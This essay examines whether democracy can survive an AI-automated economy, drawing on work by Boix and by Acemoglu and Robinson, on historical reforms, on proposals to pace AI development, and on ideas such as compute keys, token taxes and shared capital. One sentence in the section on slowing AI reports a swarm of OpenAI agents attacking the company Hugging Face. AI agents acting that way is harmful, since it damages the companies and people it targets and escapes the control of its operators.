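Acemoglu and Robinson argue that taxing natural resources does little harm to production, so voters tax them heavily, which gives the elite more reason to overthrow democracy. This incentive could be stronger or weaker in an AI economy, because companies can move their software quickly but can't move their power stations.

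Boix thinks rich democracies are unlikely to collapse, partly because politicians who ignore a crisis lose elections. But he warns that employers and voters could stop sharing an interest in public schools and health care. Companies that hire few people may oppose such spending, while voters without good jobs may demand money instead.

Owners could also use their money to stop politicians from responding. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of campaign contributions in federal elections until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012.

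His optimism applies mainly to what he calls quasi-automation, in which companies still need highly skilled people. He considers this the most probable outcome. He discusses the economics of full automation, but mentions a "robotized" police force only in passing and does not examine what would happen if nobody's cooperation were needed. He is much less hopeful about poorer countries, which could lose their factories to rich ones, and about dictatorships, where no election forces the ruler to respond.

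Voters can react before automation is complete. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that people shut out of a booming economy will be furious and may stop the boom. A ban on some kinds of automation could protect democracy by keeping people necessary for longer, even if it were bad economic policy. Governments also have a financial reason to worry. Dorrell writes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment provided about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain.

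### Generosity at 5 percent of output

An elite with nothing to fear might still look after everyone because it would cost so little. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year, so the average income is 1 unit. Machines then raise output twentyfold, to 2,000 units, and ten owners receive all of it. Paying every person today's average income would take 100 units, or 5 percent of output. The owners would keep the other 1,900 units, 19 times today's total output.

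The owners would not have to be very kind to agree to this. Suppose an extra unit is worth half as much to a person with twice the income. Each owner has about 190 units after paying, so an extra unit is worth roughly 190 times as much to someone living on 1 unit. An owner who cares 1 percent as much about a stranger as about himself would want to pay. Today's elite would have to care far more. In the original example, the elite has 60 units and the other 90 people share 40. Raising everyone to the average would take 50 of the elite's units and leave the elite no richer than anyone else.

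*The benevolence of the butcher* objects that generous companies would be exceptions as long as companies had no incentive to be generous. That is probably true, but a few exceptions might be enough. A single owner with a tenth of the output could use half of his income to support everyone. Generous owners would also fall behind slowly. If two owners start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 20 percent a year and the more generous one's by 19 percent, the generous owner still has about two thirds as much as the other after 50 years.

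The 5 percent could be too low. If machines compete with people for land and energy, housing and food could become much more expensive. Suppose people spend 30 percent of their income on them and their prices rise tenfold while other prices stay the same. Keeping everyone at today's standard of living would then cost 18.5 percent of output, which is still affordable but takes more goodwill.

Growth creates more wealth but not more political power. However rich a country becomes, it has one army and one highest court, and a party that gains a majority in parliament takes it from somebody else. An elite can give everyone a comfortable income while keeping nearly all its wealth, but it has to give up control of the government if voters are to have it.

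The elite also cannot know what voters will do with their power. The guaranteed income costs 5 percent of output, but in the earlier example, voters who could tax at 60 percent took about half of output from the elite after wages had collapsed. If the only deterrent to a coup were a small loss of output, voters might have to limit themselves to a tax of 11 percent. With output up twentyfold, even that tax would pay everyone more than twice today's average income, though they could still have almost no say in how their country is run.

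Boix cites research finding that inequality does not destabilize democracy in highly developed countries, apparently because the rich hardly notice an extra unit of tax. A very rich elite may therefore be more willing to tolerate voters. But its members may still care who commands the army, who writes the rules for AI and whether a new government might prosecute them. Some may also have projects that could use any amount of money, such as settling other planets.

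An elite could still grant some political rights without risking its control, such as honest courts for disputes between neighbours, elected town councils and the freedom to emigrate. These would make people's lives better, but they would not stop the elite from reducing the guaranteed income later. People who had no other income and no say in national government could do little about it.

### How much conviction can explain

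Elites have sometimes made expensive concessions because enough people thought those concessions were right. The best-known case is Britain's campaign against slavery. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, most of whom had nothing to gain from ending it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and spent decades trying to suppress it elsewhere. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for about sixty years.

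Historians disagree about how much of this to attribute to conscience. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament acted, and most historians now accept at least that point.

Pressure probably played a larger part in ending slavery itself. In December 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and the authorities killed or executed more than 500 of them. After the revolt, keeping slavery seemed likely to mean more bloodshed. The Reform Act then weakened the slave owners in Parliament, which voted for abolition in August 1833. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40 percent of a year's government spending. It gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working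 for their former owners without pay for several more years.

Conviction had an effect partly because the people who held it already had influence over Parliament. It also helped that the cost fell mostly on taxpayers and sugar buyers, who each paid a little, and that compensation made it easier for the slave owners to give way. In an automated economy, the cost to each owner could also be small, because a decent income for everyone would take only a small share of his wealth. But conviction might not have the same effect if voters no longer had any influence over the people who controlled the machines.

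Women's suffrage is a better test of whether people will share political power without a threat of force. In New Zealand, nearly 32,000 women signed a petition in 1893, and an all-male parliament gave women the vote that year. Swiss men rejected votes for women by about two to one in a referendum in 1959, then approved them by a similar margin in 1971. No war or revolution forced the change, though there had been protests, and the government was embarrassed that it could not fully sign the European Convention on Human Rights.

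Elsewhere the causes of women's suffrage are harder to separate. British suffragettes smashed windows and set fire to buildings before the First World War, and women over 30 got the vote in 1918, after millions had done war work. Politicians also supported women's suffrage when they expected it to help their party. Even New Zealand's bill passed the upper house by only two votes, after two opponents changed sides to embarrass the premier.

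Giving women the vote roughly halved each man's share of the electorate, so people do sometimes give up political power without a serious threat. But women's suffrage did not move power from one class to another, because rich and poor families both gained voters, and the men who ran the government usually kept their jobs. An elite that no longer needed human labor would be giving up much more if it gave real power to everyone else.

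Carvalho expects sympathy to fade once owners live apart from everyone else, and notes that Americans of different classes already lead increasingly separate lives. He adds that a separate elite might keep new medicines and scientific knowledge for itself.

The campaign against slavery is partly evidence against him. Few of the people who signed the petitions of 1792 had met an enslaved person, while planters, who lived among enslaved people, defended slavery. People can sympathize with those they have never met, and living close together does not guarantee sympathy. But the petitioners heard the arguments against slavery in churches and public meetings, from neighbours who took those arguments seriously. Owners who lived only among other owners might never hear such arguments.

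People who join an elite may also differ from everyone else before they have any power. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) studied MBA students as future members of the elite and found that they tolerated more inequality than the general public. The researchers could not tell whether business schools attract such people or make them that way. Students' answers are weak evidence of what they would do with an army of machines, and political leaders may think differently from business leaders.

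## The speed of the transition

People who expect automation to weaken them could try to settle the rules while they still have leverage. They would have to organize, agree on what they want and get it into law, which has taken anywhere from months to most of a century.

### How long reform used to take

Britain took 96 years to get from the Reform Act of 1832 to equal votes for men and women.

| Reform | Years since the last one | Main groups that gained the vote |
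| --- | --- | --- |
| 1832 | – | Middle-class men |
| 1867 | 35 | Working men in towns |
| 1884 | 17 | Farm labourers and miners with their own households |
| 1918 | 34 | The remaining men, and most women over 30 |
| 1928 | 10 | The remaining women over 21 |

A farm labourer who was 20 during the Swing riots would have been 74 when householders like him got the vote.

Parliament resisted for much of that time, but people outside it also needed decades to organize. The Chartists, Britain's first mass working-class movement, demanded votes for all men in 1838. Parliament rejected their three large petitions over the next ten years, and the movement then faded. Trade unions became legal in 1824 and held their first lasting national congress in 1868. They helped found the Labour Party in 1900, and it first governed in 1924.

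Some movements have grown much faster. The Polish trade union Solidarity came out of a wave of strikes in August 1980 and had about ten million members a year later. It recruited in shipyards and factories, and built on the Catholic Church and on dissident groups that had formed after earlier strikes. The government crushed it in December 1981, but Poland's factories still couldn't run without people, which gave Solidarity a second chance. After new strikes in 1988, the government agreed to talks and partly free elections.

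Writing the rules is usually much quicker than building a movement. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) found that 148 constitution-making processes since 1789 took an average of 16 months, with a median of 10. Myanmar's generals took 17 years to produce their 2008 constitution, while American officials drafted the basic form of Japan's in little more than a week in 1946.

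Haste tends to favour whoever is already organized. In February 1938, Romania's king enacted a constitution that made him a dictator 15 days after a new cabinet took office. Those 15 days included a referendum in which people voted aloud under a state of siege. Ginsburg and colleagues think very fast processes leave the public no time to mobilize, though they call their evidence anecdotal. They also found that constitutions written mainly by presidents, kings or other executives gave legislatures significantly less power.

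Aydin-Cakir's *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty* compares Egypt and Tunisia after the 2011 uprisings. In both countries the largest party in parliament was Islamist and held just over 40 percent of the seats. Egypt finished its constitution in eight months, with little public consultation. Tunisia planned to take one year and took two, partly because trade unionists, lawyers and women's groups kept forcing the drafters to revise the text. Tunisia's constitution gave judges much stronger protection.

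Across 140 countries, longer processes also went with more guarantees for courts. But a long process may mean only that no side was strong enough to dictate terms, and Aydin-Cakir uses duration as a measure of how evenly power is spread. In that case, prolonging the talks would achieve nothing by itself. The extra protection did not save either constitution. Egypt's army suspended the Egyptian constitution in July 2013, and Tunisia's president replaced the Tunisian one in 2022 after dismissing the parliament.

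### How fast AI is moving

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, the best model METR had tested reached at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can reliably measure. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have each estimated that this kind of measure now doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in the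 ten months typically needed to make a constitution.

These are mostly software tasks with a clear right answer, so a model that can do 16 hours of this work can't necessarily do two days of an office manager's job. Organizations also adopt new tools slowly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results, so its response was slow and inconsistent.

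Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ widely. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as its estimate for the first general AI system. In a survey published in June by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Differing definitions explain part of the gap. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

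Physical work will probably take longer to automate, because a company can copy a program onto a million computers in a day but has to build each robot. Manufacturers installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of those repeat a few movements in one place. Building a billion robots would take about 16 years if production grew by 50 percent every year, or about ten if it doubled every year. AI might design better robots and factories, but the factories would still need metal, motors and electricity.

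Nurses, electricians, miners and infantry could therefore keep their leverage for years after programmers and accountants lose theirs. But a government may become hard to resist before it has replaced all of them, because much of the work of watching a population is desk work.

### The last chance to bargain

If people will soon lose the power to threaten an elite, it seems they should use it now and refuse temporary concessions. In the example economy of 100 units, the poor live on 40 and could get 50 by revolting. When *q*, the chance that a threat returns, is close to zero, a one-year transfer gives them the equivalent of only about 43 a year, so they should insist on the vote, which brings them 70.

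But AI may not give anyone such an obvious last chance. Suppose the threat continues from year to year until, at some unknown date, machines end it for good. The elite could pay the largest transfer every year until then instead of accepting democracy. It would keep 30 units a year, the same as under democracy, and then 60 once the threat ended, or 95 if wages had also collapsed.

Whether the poor should accept depends on how long they expect the payments to last. The table gives the value of the payments to them as a steady yearly income, using the same discount factor of 0.9. If that income is below 50, they would do better to revolt.

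| Chance each year that the threat ends for good | Value if wages then hold | Value if wages then collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 percent | 64 | 56 |
| 11 percent | 55 | 38 |
| 30 percent | 48 | 23 |
| Certain | 43 | 12 |

An even chance that the threat ends by 2050 implies a chance of about 3 percent each year, while an even chance by 2032 implies about 11 percent. People who believe the slower forecast can therefore reasonably accept payments even if they expect their wages to collapse eventually. People who believe the faster one should accept them only if they expect their wages to hold. If the faster forecast is right but most people believe the slower one, they will accept payments and find out too late that they needed the vote.

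The owners of AI companies see their newest models first, so they may realize before the public does that human labor will soon be unnecessary. They would then have a reason to be generous with money and slow to change the rules. A large temporary payment from an elite that refuses to discuss anything permanent is therefore grounds for some suspicion, although a government might also make one because people have lost their jobs.

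### What outlasts the threat

The argument for demanding the vote also assumes that the elite can't take it back. Suppose the elite can, and the poor receive 70 units a year until they lose the vote and 5 a year afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the poor still prefer the vote to a revolt if they keep it for at least 12 years. If they cared more about the distant future, with a discount factor of 0.98, they would have to keep it for at least 59 years. A settlement can therefore satisfy the people who negotiate it even if their children receive only 5 units a year.

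German workers made a bargain of this kind in November 1918. Workers' and soldiers' councils had taken over the cities, and six days after the announcement of the Kaiser's abdication, the main employers signed an agreement recognizing the trade unions and accepting an eight-hour day. By the end of 1923, the danger of revolution had passed and inflation had ruined the unions' finances. A government decree that December let employers return to a ten-hour day in many cases.

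Some agreements last because the elite acquires a new reason to keep them. King John accepted Magna Carta in June 1215 after rebel barons had taken London. The pope annulled it ten weeks later at John's request. John's son Henry III reissued it in 1225 in return for a tax, and later kings confirmed it many times, often because they too wanted money.

An elite with enough machines might never need to tax its people, so a settlement that protects them would need some other support. Rival owners or foreign governments that control part of the hardware might enforce it. People who bargain early should probably use some of their leverage to get such enforcers into the agreement, even if they have to accept a smaller share of the wealth, because an enforceable promise of 55 units could be worth more than an unenforceable promise of 70.

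### Sudden shocks and slow erosion

A slow transition gives people more time to organize, but it might never give them a strong enough reason to do so. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Power looms drove down their pay over a generation, and weavers in scattered cottages found it hard to strike together. Parliament refused their repeated requests for a minimum wage. In the United States, the share of private-sector workers in unions has fallen from about a third in the 1950s to about 6 percent. There were some bitter strikes, but American workers never lost enough in a single year to make them all resist at once.

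A sudden loss of jobs is harder to ignore than a gradual one, but it may bring temporary concessions first, because governments can send out money much faster than they can agree on new institutions. When Covid closed much of the American economy in March 2020, Congress approved about $2.2 trillion of relief within two weeks of the president's declaration of a national emergency. Most of the help to households was temporary, and an extra unemployment payment of $600 a week ended after four months. After the crash of 1929, Congress took almost six years to pass the laws that created Social Security and protected the right to form unions, and both laws are still in force. The two crises differed in many ways, however, and in 2020 most people expected to return to work.

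In a crisis, people may also support somebody who takes their power away. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler came to power, and quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that the century's worst dictators emerged when the world had just changed the most.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work Dorrell describes, find that wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough, but can collapse even before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investment creates new uses for workers. Slower automation would then keep people comfortable for longer, but it would also give them less reason to bargain.

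Ordinary people might have the best chance of influencing the rules if automation suddenly replaced office workers first. Millions of people could lose their jobs within a year or two, while drivers, nurses and power workers could still stop the economy by striking. Unlike in a slow decline, people would see what was coming before they had lost most of their leverage. But the drivers and nurses would still have to take risks for the office workers, whose jobs they might not see as their concern.

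In recent strikes, workers have used their leverage to preserve it. Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in writing scripts. American dockworkers struck in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, Dorrell reports, but not the total ban on automation they wanted. Both groups bargained mainly for themselves. The writers' contract ran for less than three years and the dockworkers' runs until 2030, so each group has to win its protection again, perhaps when its members are easier to replace.

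Governments and citizens may also adopt AI at different speeds. Bullock and colleagues use an idea from Acemoglu and Robinson, who describe liberty as a narrow corridor in which the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could make the state too powerful, or make private groups so powerful that the state can't govern them. A slow transition in which the police had AI ten years before journalists and opposition parties might do more harm to liberty than a fast one in which everyone got it at the same time.

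### Proposals to slow AI down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was also worried by the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

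He wants the time mainly for safety research, but he adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. An extra year or two is enough time to write most constitutions but not to build a labour movement from nothing, so people would have to rely on the parties and unions they already have.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. It also reports that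 Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period would matter most when development would otherwise be fastest, which is also the most dangerous case. Suppose AI needs six more generations of models before it can do nearly all cognitive work, and automated research can produce each one in two weeks. Without a waiting period, the process would take 12 weeks. If developers had to wait 14 days before using each new model to help build the next, the process would take about five and a half months. With a 90-day wait, it would take about 20 months. But the rule restricts only the use of new models in research. A company could still sell them to employers at once, and people could lose their leverage to models that already exist.

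OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring intelligence partly by how well a model predicts text (its perplexity), and say that society must decide how far AI should exceed people. They don't give a number for the limits or say who would enforce them.

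A limit of this kind could prevent people from losing control of a vastly superior machine and still do nothing to protect workers' bargaining power. Employers could replace their staff with a system that is only as good as an ordinary worker if it cost a tenth as much.

Critics of Amodei's plan object for opposing reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies would be able to write them and keep everyone else out. This worry is reasonable, but letting companies set the pace of AI would give them even more control over it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's standards are far too low, and that by racing towards superintelligence,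 Anthropic encourages its rivals to do the same.

Anthropic can't slow the field by itself for long. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he has concluded only a law can make every company comply. Congress would have to pass it while the companies still depend on the government for permits, contracts and protection.

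### Rules that come too early

*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a series of essays, describes AI as a reason to renegotiate society's fundamental structures. If people do this early, they will have more leverage but will know less about the economy they are making rules for. For example, the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and legislators had to add such duties before the law took effect in 2024.

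In the example economy, the poor now earn 40 units a year and might be pleased to secure a guarantee of that amount. If machines then raised output from 100 units to 2,000, the guarantee would be worth only 2 percent of output, while a right to 40 percent of output would be worth 800 units. Both rules would cost the elite the same when it signed them, and people who didn't expect such growth might not care which one they got.

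Early rules can also bind people who had no part in making them. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because one generation had no right to govern the next. By coincidence, Jones cites research that predicts national constitutions will last 19 years on average. Half last no more than nine, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. Most early rules would therefore probably not last long enough to bind people for generations.

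James Madison replied to Jefferson that an expiry date on laws would set off violent struggles, especially over property, between people who wanted to keep the old arrangements and people who wanted new ones. Under automation, the outcome could be clear in advance, because ordinary people who agreed in 2027 to renegotiate everything in 2046 might have nothing left to bargain with by then.

They could reduce this risk by keeping the old rules in force until a majority of voters approved new ones. As long as the courts enforced this requirement, an elite that wanted a change would have to offer voters something for it. It would also be safer to settle early who votes, who can inspect the machines and who can veto a change, and to leave tax rates and payments for later. People can make sensible decisions about voting, inspection and vetoes without knowing what the machines will be able to do,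 and they can correct a bad tax rate later if they still have the vote.

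## New kinds of property

People who set the rules early must also decide who owns the machines. What owners have feared from voters has often depended on what they owned. A banker can move most of his fortune abroad before a hostile parliament taxes it, which a landowner can't do with his fields.

### Land, money and the vote

*Democracy and inequality* (Boix, 2001) explains the difference with a model of taxation. Voters with below-average incomes want to tax the rich, but they stop raising the rate when a higher one would bring in less money, because owners would invest less or move their capital away. Land and natural resources can't be moved, so voters can tax them almost to the point of confiscation. In the model, the rich compare what voters would take with what it would cost to keep them from voting. Democracy therefore becomes more likely as inequality falls, or as more of a country's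 wealth becomes mobile.

Suppose an elite receives 100 units of income a year. Voters can tax income from immobile assets at 60 percent, but mobile assets leave if the income from them is taxed at more than 10 percent. If 80 units come from immobile assets and 20 from mobile ones, the elite would pay 50 in tax. If the split is reversed, it would pay 20. If excluding voters cost 30 units a year, the elite would exclude them in the first case but not in the second.

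Immobile wealth does less harm to democracy when many people own some of it. In *Democracy and redistribution*, Boix contrasts the early success of democracy in rural Norway, Switzerland and the northeastern United States with its failure in countries where a landowning class was powerful. Where most families own a farm, most voters gain little from a heavy tax on land.

Acemoglu and Robinson agree about mobility in their later book and add that force damages some kinds of wealth more than others. A field still grows wheat after a coup, but a factory may lose its skilled workers, suppliers and foreign customers.

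Samuels and Thomson, in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, emphasize labor instead. Landowners wanted political control over farm workers, who might otherwise demand higher wages or leave. When machines reduced the need for those workers, landowners had less reason to oppose democracy. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because, according to *Landowners and Democracy*, the broadest earlier cross-country comparisons, including Boix's, measured how concentrated landholding was, not how much labor the landowners needed.

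The two explanations have different implications for AI. If landowners feared taxes, the owners of AI will fear voters more the easier their property is to tax. If landowners feared losing control of their workers, the owners of an automated company won't share that fear, whatever kind of property they own. The American South offers some support for the second explanation. Machines picked less than a tenth of its cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970, and Black southerners regained the vote in between. But they needed a mass movement and federal law to win it, so the planters' declining need for labor at most helped.

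### What the owners of AI own

AI wealth consists of several assets that differ as much as land and money do. The table compares them with farmland. Some entries are rough, and engineers could change the properties they describe, for example by building locks into chips.

| Asset | Can it move? | Can voters divide it? | Can the owner copy it? | Can a state seize it? | Does it work without the owner's cooperation? | Effect on the owner's view of democracy |
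| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmland | No | Easily | No | Easily | Yes | Hostile, unless many people own land |
| Data centres | No | By sharing out computing time | No | Yes | For a while, if staff stay | More hostile, though the next one can go elsewhere |
| Chips | Yes, until installed | Easily | No | Yes, if it can find them | Usually, unless the maker can lock them | Mixed |
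| Power stations | No | By sharing out electricity | No | Easily | Yes, if staff stay | More hostile |
| Model weights | Instantly | By copying them | Yes, almost for free | It can take a copy | Yes, but they go out of date | Less hostile |
| Robots | Yes, slowly | Easily | No | Yes | Only if the maker can't disable them | Mixed |
| Claims on space resources | Already out of reach | Only on paper | No | It can seize the company on Earth | Not yet | Less hostile once the equipment needs nothing from Earth |

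Model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned, are the most mobile asset in the table. A government that seizes one copy can't stop the owner from using another copy abroad. The owner has more to fear from theft than from taxation, and so wants good courts and strict secrecy laws, which a dictatorship might also provide.

A data centre is harder to classify because nobody can move it, but its chips soon become obsolete. If the chips last five years and a heavy tax leads the owner to stop replacing them, a fifth of the tax base disappears each year. Within a single year, the owner can therefore escape the tax only slightly more easily than a landowner can, but over a decade they can escape it by investing elsewhere. A power station lasts much longer, so it is more like land.

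A government may also be unable to use an asset it has seized. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took powers over the decisions of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the factory that finished most of Nexperia's chips. Carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. A government that seized an AI company's buildings could similarly lack the model weights, the spare parts or the passwords.

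Whether owners will fear voters depends on which of these assets earns most of the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats production as a combination of machines and the instructions that operate them, neither of which is much use without the other. Once AI can supply all the instructions, companies can copy it onto any hardware they have, so instructions become abundant while hardware stays scarce. Similarly, in a city with a million taxi drivers and a thousand taxis, most of the fares would go to the taxis' owners. In the model, physical capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent, while the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero.

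The software's share might rise for some years first, and a company with the only adequate model could keep charging a lot for it. But if the long-run prediction is right, it weakens Boix's case for optimism about AI, which rests partly on owners' ability to move software and know-how abroad. Late in the transition, most wealth would instead be in data centres, power stations and robots. Their owners would have nearly as much reason to fear voters as the landlords had, and perhaps as little to lose from a coup.

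### What the owners need from the state

Almost every asset in the table needs something from a government before it can earn money. A data centre needs planning permission and a lot of electricity. In the early 2020s, Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin because power was short. Chips need export licences to reach many foreign customers. Even model weights need courts that will punish anyone who steals them.

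Space companies need governments too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon or other celestial bodies, and requires them to authorize and supervise what their companies do there. A 2015 US law lets American companies own the resources they extract. An American company that mined an asteroid would therefore rely on that law for its ownership rights, which other countries might not recognize, and it would need a licence for every launch.

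This dependence gives leverage to whoever controls the state, and voters have that leverage only while they can choose the government. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the United States government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Congress had not voted for this charge. A president who can use export licences to raise money could also use them to win a company's political support.

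Voters can use the leverage more directly in local government. That same month, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developers then pursued the project outside the city limits. A town can protect itself this way, but it would need many others to join it to bargain over anything larger.

A government's leverage also shrinks once an owner has what he needs. He needs planning permission only once, and although he needs electricity every day, he may build his own power station. The government could keep its leverage by granting operating licences that expire every few years. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Owners would find this harder to evade than a tax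 because they would have to pay before they built anything. But citizens would still depend on the government to pass the money on.

### A personal share of computing power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a government that shares out the wealth from AI can later withhold it, and suggests sharing out power as well. Each citizen would get a unique key to a portion of computing power, and only that person could activate that portion or lease it to others. People could then withhold their computing power much as workers can now withhold their labor.

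Suppose the keys cover 30 percent of a country's computing power, and output falls in proportion to the computing power withheld. If 60 percent of holders refused to activate their keys after a coup, output would fall by 18 percent. In the earlier example economy, after wages have collapsed, a permanent loss of that size would raise the highest tax rate voters could set without provoking a coup from zero to about 20 percent.

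A strike of this kind would have some advantages over a strike by workers. Nobody would have to face the police, and the owner couldn't hire replacements, because other people's keys would not open the same computers. But people with no other income would need their lease payments, and they would probably sign long leases if these paid more. Someone who had leased out a key for ten years couldn't withhold it until the lease ended.

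The share could also shrink without anyone taking it away. If the keys covered 30 percent of today's chips but no new ones, and total computing power doubled every year, the keys would cover less than 1 percent of the total after five years. To prevent this, the right would have to apply to a fixed share of all chips, including future ones.

The hardest question is who controls the locks. A government or chipmaker that could replace a lost key could presumably also cancel a working one, and owners would have a strong incentive to build chips without locks. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so inspectors could check for locks at the factory, and an override could require the consent of several bodies, some of them abroad. Key holders would then depend on those bodies much as voters depend on courts. They would find it hard to threaten the machines in person if governments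 put AI infrastructure far from population centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The proposal is meant to keep rival states' threats of sabotage from escalating, but the distance would also keep crowds away.

### A tax on tokens

Other proposals would leave ownership unchanged and take part of the income. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models read and produce. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would owe ten cents for each dollar it billed a customer. The money would go to the customer's country, so companies could not avoid the tax by moving data centres abroad, and countries without their own AI companies would get some revenue.

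The cloud companies that run the models would enforce it by checking the number of tokens an AI company reports against their own records. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the inspections would work today, because the other two methods have unsolved technical problems. A company could also avoid cloud providers by running a freely available model on its own chips.

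Small countries might find it hard to keep such a tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, and Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since the European Union has regulated American technology companies despite American opposition.

The tax also has an unresolved gap. It would apply only to sales to final consumers, so as not to discourage investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no token tax on the AI, even though replacing workers is what reduces wage tax revenue.

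Growiec and colleagues think a token tax would help for a while and then fade, because it falls on software, whose share of income they expect to shrink. Suppose AI services earn 20 units in an economy of 100. A 10 percent tax on those earnings raises 2 percent of output. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and AI services earn only 10 of them, the same tax raises 0.1 percent. Revenue from a hardware tax would last longer, though owners would try to build in countries without one.

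Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. That is sensible, but governments could still lose that incentive after the tax is passed. They would then have every reason to keep collecting it and could spend the money on their own supporters.

### Shares for everyone

Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. In one version, large companies transfer some of their stock to a public fund, which issues an equal number of special shares to each person. The fund could base companies' contributions on their sales in the country to discourage them from leaving. The payments would grow with the capital stock, whereas a basic income would need a rule to increase it, which owners would lobby against.

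They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. This happened in Russia, where the government began giving nearly 150 million people vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into investment funds that later collapsed, and managers and a few financiers ended up with most of the valuable companies.

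A ban on selling protects citizens' shares from buyers, but it may make them less safe from the government. If citizens and billionaires hold the same kind of share, a government that cancels one person's shares alarms every investor. But the government can reduce payments on a special kind that only citizens hold and nobody can trade without touching anyone else's property.

Legal title in a person's own name gives little protection by itself. In late 2010, Viktor Orbán's government told about three million Hungarians to move their private pension savings to the state or lose the right to earn further state pension. Nearly all complied. A constitution could protect citizens' shares, as South Africa's protects private property, but Orbán's party had enough seats to rewrite Hungary's.

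Shares also don't necessarily give their holders any control. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a sixth of Meta but has most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Citizens could receive half of an AI company's profits and still have no say over what its systems do.

A public wealth fund keeps people from selling their shares, because the government holds the assets for everyone. But the government also decides how to vote the shares and whether to pay a dividend, and the dividend can shrink, as Alaska's has. In August 2025, the United States government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. The deal made the government a large shareholder but gave ordinary Americans no dividend and no vote.

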